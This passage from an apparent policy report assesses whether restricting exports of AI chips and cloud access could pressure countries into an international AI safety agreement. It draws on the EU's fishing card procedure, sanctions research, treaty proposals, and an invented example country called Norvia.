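On 6 December Anwar said that negotiations were continuing and that tens of thousands of workers could be affected. He had raised the matter with Singapore's prime minister and might also discuss it with Indonesia's president. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026), he thought that a common position among members of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian countries, would strengthen their case. Four of the five countries that BIS singled out belong to ASEAN, and naming them together gave them a reason to bargain jointly.

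### Conditions about China rather than AI safety

In these rules and cases, the US government wanted to know who would receive the chips, who would use them and whether they might reach China. None of the conditions required a government to make AI development safer. A country could meet every demand made of Malaysia and still let a local company train a dangerous model without testing it.

The tier rule of January 2025 came closest to an exception. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised it as offering access to buyers and countries willing to accept "safety and security mitigations", but the conditions for approved operators mainly concerned guarding data centres, protecting stored models from theft and accounting for chips. The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned. That could have kept a dangerous model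 away from some users, but it set no requirements for developing or testing one. BIS removed this control in November 2026 along with most of the rest of the rule.

The G42 deal included some language on safety, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised "world-leading standards for safe, trusted, and responsible AI" in coordination with both governments. But American officials had pressed G42 over its Chinese suppliers, and they praised the deal for replacing Huawei.

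Conditions about customers and suppliers are also easier to define than conditions about safety. An inspector can check whether a server rack contains Huawei equipment, but deciding whether a country supervises its AI companies well enough would require an agreed standard and people able to apply it.

### Proposals to tie access to an AI agreement

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes that states create an International AI Organization to certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies or AI projects. The organization would check whether a country's rules and enforcement met an international standard. Member states could then refuse to export specialised hardware to countries without a certificate, and could ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from those countries.

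The design borrows from existing bodies that oversee aviation and shipping and combat money laundering. Like the fishing cards, it makes a government answer for companies under its control. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country might have to apply both the export and import restrictions itself to be certified. Each new member would then leave outsiders with fewer places to trade, so the pressure would grow with the group. The requirement would also make the group hard to start, because the first members would give up trade before they had many partners.

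Cullen O'Keefe put more emphasis on rewards in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The name refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies commit to regulating the most advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits with other countries, and preventing non-members from undermining the first two commitments. Export controls on AI hardware and cloud computing would be among the tools for the third commitment. A country that joined would therefore get something it might not otherwise have, which could make the demand look less like a way to protect American companies' lead.

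The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until they can do so safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model, and would track AI chips to verify that the limit was followed. Members would withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from countries outside the treaty. They could also take stronger action against any country, member or not, that appeared to be building superintelligence.

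With China in the coalition, a country outside it would have fewer places to buy chips. Under today's American controls, a country that loses access to Nvidia can at least try to buy from Huawei. If both governments enforced the treaty, a country cut off from one's chips could not turn to the other's. But the plan depends on cooperation between the United States and China, whose rivalry produced the current controls, and its drafters acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

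All three proposals withhold chips to press countries to join, and that pressure has failed if a country stays outside. The draft treaty also withholds them to keep outsiders from training a dangerous model. A refusal could therefore succeed even if it never persuaded the government to join, as long as the country couldn't get enough computing power elsewhere.

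## How far the fishing evidence applies to chips and cloud services

The record of the fishing cards is relevant to recruitment pressure, where suppliers want a government to change its rules. It has little bearing on whether a refusal can deprive a dangerous AI project of computing power, which depends on supply. The fishing evidence applies best to countries that host data centres full of imported chips but have no leading AI developers of their own. It applies poorly to countries that can make their own chips, or whose leaders treat advanced AI as a matter of national security. Even with the data centre hosts, suppliers would have no agreed standard or inspecting body, whereas the EU had some version of both.

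### What research on sanctions adds

Political scientists have studied hundreds of threats to restrict trade, some by buyers and some by sellers. They often argue that threats should succeed more often than the sanctions that follow them, because a government that would give in to a ban, and believes the ban is coming, does better to give in early and avoid the losses. Sanctions therefore tend to fall on the governments most prepared to bear the losses. Because of this selection problem, a study that counts only imposed sanctions makes economic pressure look weaker than it is.

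Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, looked for cases that ended at the threat stage, before any sanctions began. Sanctions had a 34% success rate in the standard dataset at the time, but only five of its 116 cases had ended this way. Governments often keep such threats secret, so Drezner used 195 American disputes over trade barriers, labour rights and the environment, where officials normally make threats through a formal public procedure. A case counted as a success only if the foreign government carried out its promises, so a new law that nobody enforced was not enough.

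| American demand | Cases that ended with the threat | Success rate | Cases with imposed sanctions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower trade barriers | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Labour rights | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environmental protection | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

The environmental disputes most resemble the fishing cards, and they had the best results. Elizabeth DeSombre, who collected them, found that many of the governments that gave in after sanctions did so within days, once they realised the United States was not bluffing.

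The 67% figure leaves out the 60 threats that failed and led to sanctions, so it is not the chance that a threat will work. Counting those, 90 of the 195 threats, or 46%, worked before the United States imposed anything.

The gap is even narrower in later data. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases from around the world. Of the 567 cases in which the threat was never carried out, 262 (46%) ended in a concession or a negotiated settlement, compared with 314 of the 845 cases (37%) in which sanctions were imposed. These percentages count cases with no known outcome as failures.

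Morgan and Kobayashi, two of the dataset's creators, later used a stricter definition of success that leaves out negotiated settlements. In *Talking to the Hand* (2021), they found that 134 of 625 threats succeeded (21%). Governments imposed sanctions in 285 of the remaining cases, and 93 of those succeeded (33%), so imposed sanctions did better than threats by this count. Drezner's method leaves out threats that led to sanctions, which raises the success rate for threats to 39%.

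The research supports the idea that much economic pressure works before anyone loses trade, as it did with most of the yellow cards that the EU lifted. It doesn't show that warnings generally work better than bans. Some threats also weren't serious, since the governments that made them dropped 206 of the 491 failed threats in Morgan and Kobayashi's sample. That gives a threatened government some reason to wait and see whether a threat is carried out.

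Threats can also look more effective than they are because governments choose whom to threaten. Drezner points out that a government may not bother to threaten a country that it expects to resist. The Commission has never given China a card, so the record doesn't show whether one would work there.

Morgan and Kobayashi also tested whether governments bargain as the theory assumes, and mostly found that they don't. For example, a threat should work better when the issue matters more to the country making the threat, but threats over security issues worked less often. They suggest that the theory leaves out how companies adapt. When trade stops, companies find new partners, change their business or close. They bear most of the cost at the beginning, and after that their government gains little by giving in. Morgan and Kobayashi did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the countries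 that have stayed under red cards for years, and it suggests that a long refusal of chips might also become less effective over time.

The fishing record may also be too optimistic a guide to American policy. Weber and Schneider (2022), in *Post-Cold War sanctioning*, examined 326 threatened and imposed sanctions from 1989 to 2015. The United States used sanctions most, but the EU and the UN appeared more successful, perhaps partly because they made easier demands or picked weaker targets.

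### Refusing to buy and refusing to sell

For the same value of trade, a seller's refusal can hurt a country more than a buyer's. When the EU refuses a country's fish, the country loses income but still has the fish. A refusal to supply chips leaves the country with its money but without something its companies need, and the damage can far exceed the price of the chips, because a data centre without them earns nothing from its building or power connection.

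A ban on chip exports is harder to enforce than a ban on fish imports. European officials stop fish at ports they control, whereas a chip supplier has to find out what happens to its products in other countries. The two bans also cause different losses for the businesses that have to comply. A European importer can usually buy similar tuna elsewhere, but a sale that Nvidia loses may go to a rival and help pay for the rival's next chip.

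A country that needs chips has fewer alternatives than one that sells fish. The EU accounted for 34% of the world's fish imports by value in 2018, according to Naiki and Rakpong, so most of the market remained open to a country with a red card. By contrast, a few companies control most of the supply of advanced chips.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, gives a reason why this difference could matter a great deal. In their model, a country's power over others rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the entire supply of something they need. A buyer that loses access to suppliers with 80% of the market can still compete for the other 20%. If it loses access to suppliers with 98%, only a tenth as much remains. Economies of scale, which are very large in chipmaking, add to the effect by making other suppliers poor substitutes. The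 paper mainly applies the model to financial services, though, so its estimates are not about chips.

The same model implies that such power is fragile. Clayton and colleagues estimate that countries could gain much of the security they want by diversifying their sources of a few key inputs. A competing chip industry could therefore weaken the threat well before matching Nvidia.

The success of a threat to withhold chips or cloud access depends heavily on whether the suppliers stay together. Sumaila reached a similar conclusion about fish importers. In Morgan and colleagues' dataset, 51% of sanctions by several countries succeeded, compared with 31% of those by one country. Part of the difference may be because countries join forces more readily behind a reasonable demand. IAI (2026), an Italian research institute, reports that US-EU cooperation on sanctions is declining steeply.

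Chip suppliers can also pressure companies directly, while a yellow card is always addressed to a government. In a separate paper on the choice of target, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger explain that a company may lose little by meeting a demand that is worth a lot to the country making it. The demand that G42 change suppliers seems to have been of this kind. But pressure on a government can reach companies that the supplier can't pressure directly. An AI agreement would need that, because only a government can pass a law that binds every developer in the country.

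### The cost of complying and the difficulty of checking

To meet the EU's demands, Thailand had to track thousands of vessels, inspect them in port and fine owners who broke the rules. Most countries could more easily accept limits on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, because they have no company close to building one. They would mainly have to register large data centres and find out who uses them.

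The few countries with leading developers could give up a great deal, including profits, military advantages and scientific discoveries. They would also share the gain in safety with the whole world, whereas a country that polices its own waters keeps many of the extra fish.

Drezner's theory also suggests that two governments that expect to clash again will be reluctant to make concessions, because each worries that conceding now will weaken it in the next dispute. Thailand had little reason to fear that keeping better fishing logbooks would weaken it in later disputes with Europe, but a rival of the United States could reasonably fear that conceding on AI would weaken it in later disputes with Washington.

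How clearly suppliers state the demand also matters. Morgan and Kobayashi found that threats succeeded more often when they specified what had to change. A rule that nobody may train a model above a certain amount of computing power without a licence is fairly clear, but a demand for "adequate" supervision of AI companies is not.

Inspectors could count chips more easily than they can follow boats, because data centres are fewer and stay in one place. Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, while Thailand has almost 10,000 commercial fishing vessels. But a fisheries officer can open the hold and look at the catch, while an inspector can't tell by looking at servers whether they are training a dangerous model or recommending films. To find out, inspectors would need records from the operator and its customers, who would want to protect their trade secrets.

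### Delivered chips and rented chips

A red card stops income from the next shipment onwards, but a country refused new chips can keep using its old ones. The threat to withhold chips is therefore strongest before a country has built its data centres, or while it is expanding quickly, and weakens after each delivery.

Cutting off cloud access would hurt customers immediately, and a provider could restore it almost as quickly. Providers could limit the threat to one developer's accounts. Cutting off a whole country would also harm customers such as hospitals and banks that have nothing to do with frontier AI. A government that saw this happen to a neighbour might decide never to depend on foreign providers again, even if it did not object to the demand.

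Suppliers may not be able to undo the damage from a long refusal to sell. By Morgan and Kobayashi's reasoning, companies that have moved to different hardware, rewritten their software and signed new contracts would have to pay to switch back. An offer to resume sales would then be worth less to them than the original threat had cost them.

### The target's size and the time available

The cards have mostly gone to small and middle-sized countries. Threats to withhold chips would probably also be aimed mostly at such countries, and this is a more serious limitation for AI. Illegal fishing by many small fleets adds up, so reform in Belize or Guinea does some good even if China changes nothing. The most dangerous AI projects may be concentrated in a few powerful countries, so an agreement could miss them even if every other country joined.

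The time yellow cards take also weakens the comparison. Yellow cards that ended without a ban typically lasted about two years, and many others lasted much longer or never ended. Sanctions in general take similarly long. In the dataset by Morgan and colleagues, cases with a known end lasted 2.4 years on average, although about half of all cases ended within a year. A two-year delay is tolerable for a fishery that has been declining for decades. But if a government took two years to pass an AI law, developers might by then need far fewer chips to build the same dangerous model, so the law's threshold would no longer cover it.

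The EU could wait for reforms because its procedure has stayed the same since 2008. The American three-tier system for chip exports lasted four months, less time than most governments would need to finish a reform.

### Where the precedent fits best and worst

The fishing evidence applies best to a country that earns money by hosting data centres, imports all its chips and has no frontier developer. Like a country with an open ship registry, it gains from foreign companies' business and may supervise them lightly to attract them. Belize gave up some of its registry business when its fish exports were at risk. A data centre host has more to lose and fewer alternatives, and the suppliers would be asking it to supervise an activity carried out mostly by foreigners. The responses of G42 and Malaysia, though mainly about China, suggest that such hosts take the threat of losing access to chips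 seriously.

Persuading these hosts would be useful even though they build no frontier models. If they all required a licence for large training runs, a developer that wanted to avoid the rules at home would have fewer places to rent computing power.

Research on nuclear weapons partly supports this optimism. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) studied American sanctions policy using global data from 1950 to 2000 and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law. Miller finds that the threat has since deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Most data centre hosts are in a comparable position because they have a lot to lose and no frontier project to abandon.

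The same study contains the best evidence against applying the precedent to powerful countries. Sanctions did not stop nuclear programmes that were already under way. The governments that pursued weapons after the late 1970s were inward-looking and had little to lose from American sanctions. A country with its own chip factories and leading AI companies is already developing advanced AI and is partly protected from losing foreign chips or cloud access. If its leaders also believe that falling behind in AI would endanger the country, they may accept almost any economic loss. None of the EU's successes involved a government that thought its survival depended on illegal fishing.

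Many countries fall between these extremes. An American ally with a promising AI company might depend heavily on imported chips and still resent limits on that company. In *Success of economic sanctions threats*, Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021) found that threats worked more often when the target expected heavier costs. They also measured how close two countries were by the chains of formal alliances linking them, and found that threats did better relative to imposed sanctions when ties were close. This may be because allies can judge more accurately whether a threat is serious. So if an ally of the suppliers settles at all, it might do so at the warning stage.

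### A hypothetical case

Norvia is an invented country with 100,000 AI chips, all imported. Its data centre companies plan to add 50,000 a year and rent most of the computing power to foreigners. A group of states that includes the main chip suppliers has agreed that nobody may train a model above a set size without a licence and independent safety tests. Norvia has no such law and has not joined the group. The group decides to copy the EU's procedure.

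The process begins with six months of private talks. In similar talks about fishing, Commission officials could point to treaties that many countries had joined and to the FAO's plan against illegal fishing. Norvia's ministers can reply that they owe nothing under an agreement they never signed. They offer to report large training runs but not to license them, and the suppliers disagree among themselves about whether that is enough. Without an agreed standard, the talks become a negotiation about what the standard should be.

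The group then issues a public warning and gives Norvia a year, using a procedure it had to create because American export law has none. Norvian companies try to order two years' worth of chips at once. Some fish traders also hurried to sell before a possible ban, but a chip bought early keeps working after the ban begins. The suppliers therefore limit deliveries to the planned 50,000, which already makes their warning harsher than a yellow card.

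During that year Norvia passes a licensing law, and the group asks to audit it. EU officials could compare catch certificates with vessel positions and landing records, and the EU had a fisheries control agency to help with training. No international body has the authority and staff to do the same for AI, so the group borrows experts from one member's government. Norvia's customers object that the experts might pass their secrets to competitors. After weeks of argument, the auditors see a register of chips and find it accurate. They also find that the licensing office has four employees and has never examined a training run. Vietnam has spent years at roughly this stage, with rules in place but not enough enforcement to satisfy the Commission.

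The group decides to refuse Norvia any more chips. An EU red card binds every member state, but each chip supplier has to act under its own export law, and a single large one that kept selling could make the refusal ineffective. Norvia's 150,000 existing chips all still work. After a year without deliveries, it has a quarter fewer chips than it planned, and after two years 40% fewer. Norvian companies that rent computing power abroad could lose it on the first day, so the group has to decide quickly which of them to exempt.

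After two years, Norvia has hired inspectors and refused its first licence, and it asks the supplier countries to resume chip sales. The EU has a legal test for delisting a country and a voting rule for deciding whether the country has met it. The suppliers need both, and should have agreed on them before they stopped selling. If one supplier resumes sales early, Norvia has less reason to satisfy the others, so they should resume together, as IAI advises governments to do when lifting sanctions. Miller (2019), writing about nuclear programmes, recommends that governments make relief prompt and substantial and not withhold it over unrelated disputes. Keeping other disputes separate may be hard for the United States, which was negotiating with Malaysia over tariffs and chips at the same time.

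Once deliveries resume, Norvia keeps whatever it receives, and its parliament could weaken the law as Thailand's did. The suppliers could reduce this risk by releasing chips in yearly instalments, each after a new inspection. By the time deliveries resume, three and a half years have passed since the first talks, and the group may already need to change the model size that requires a licence.
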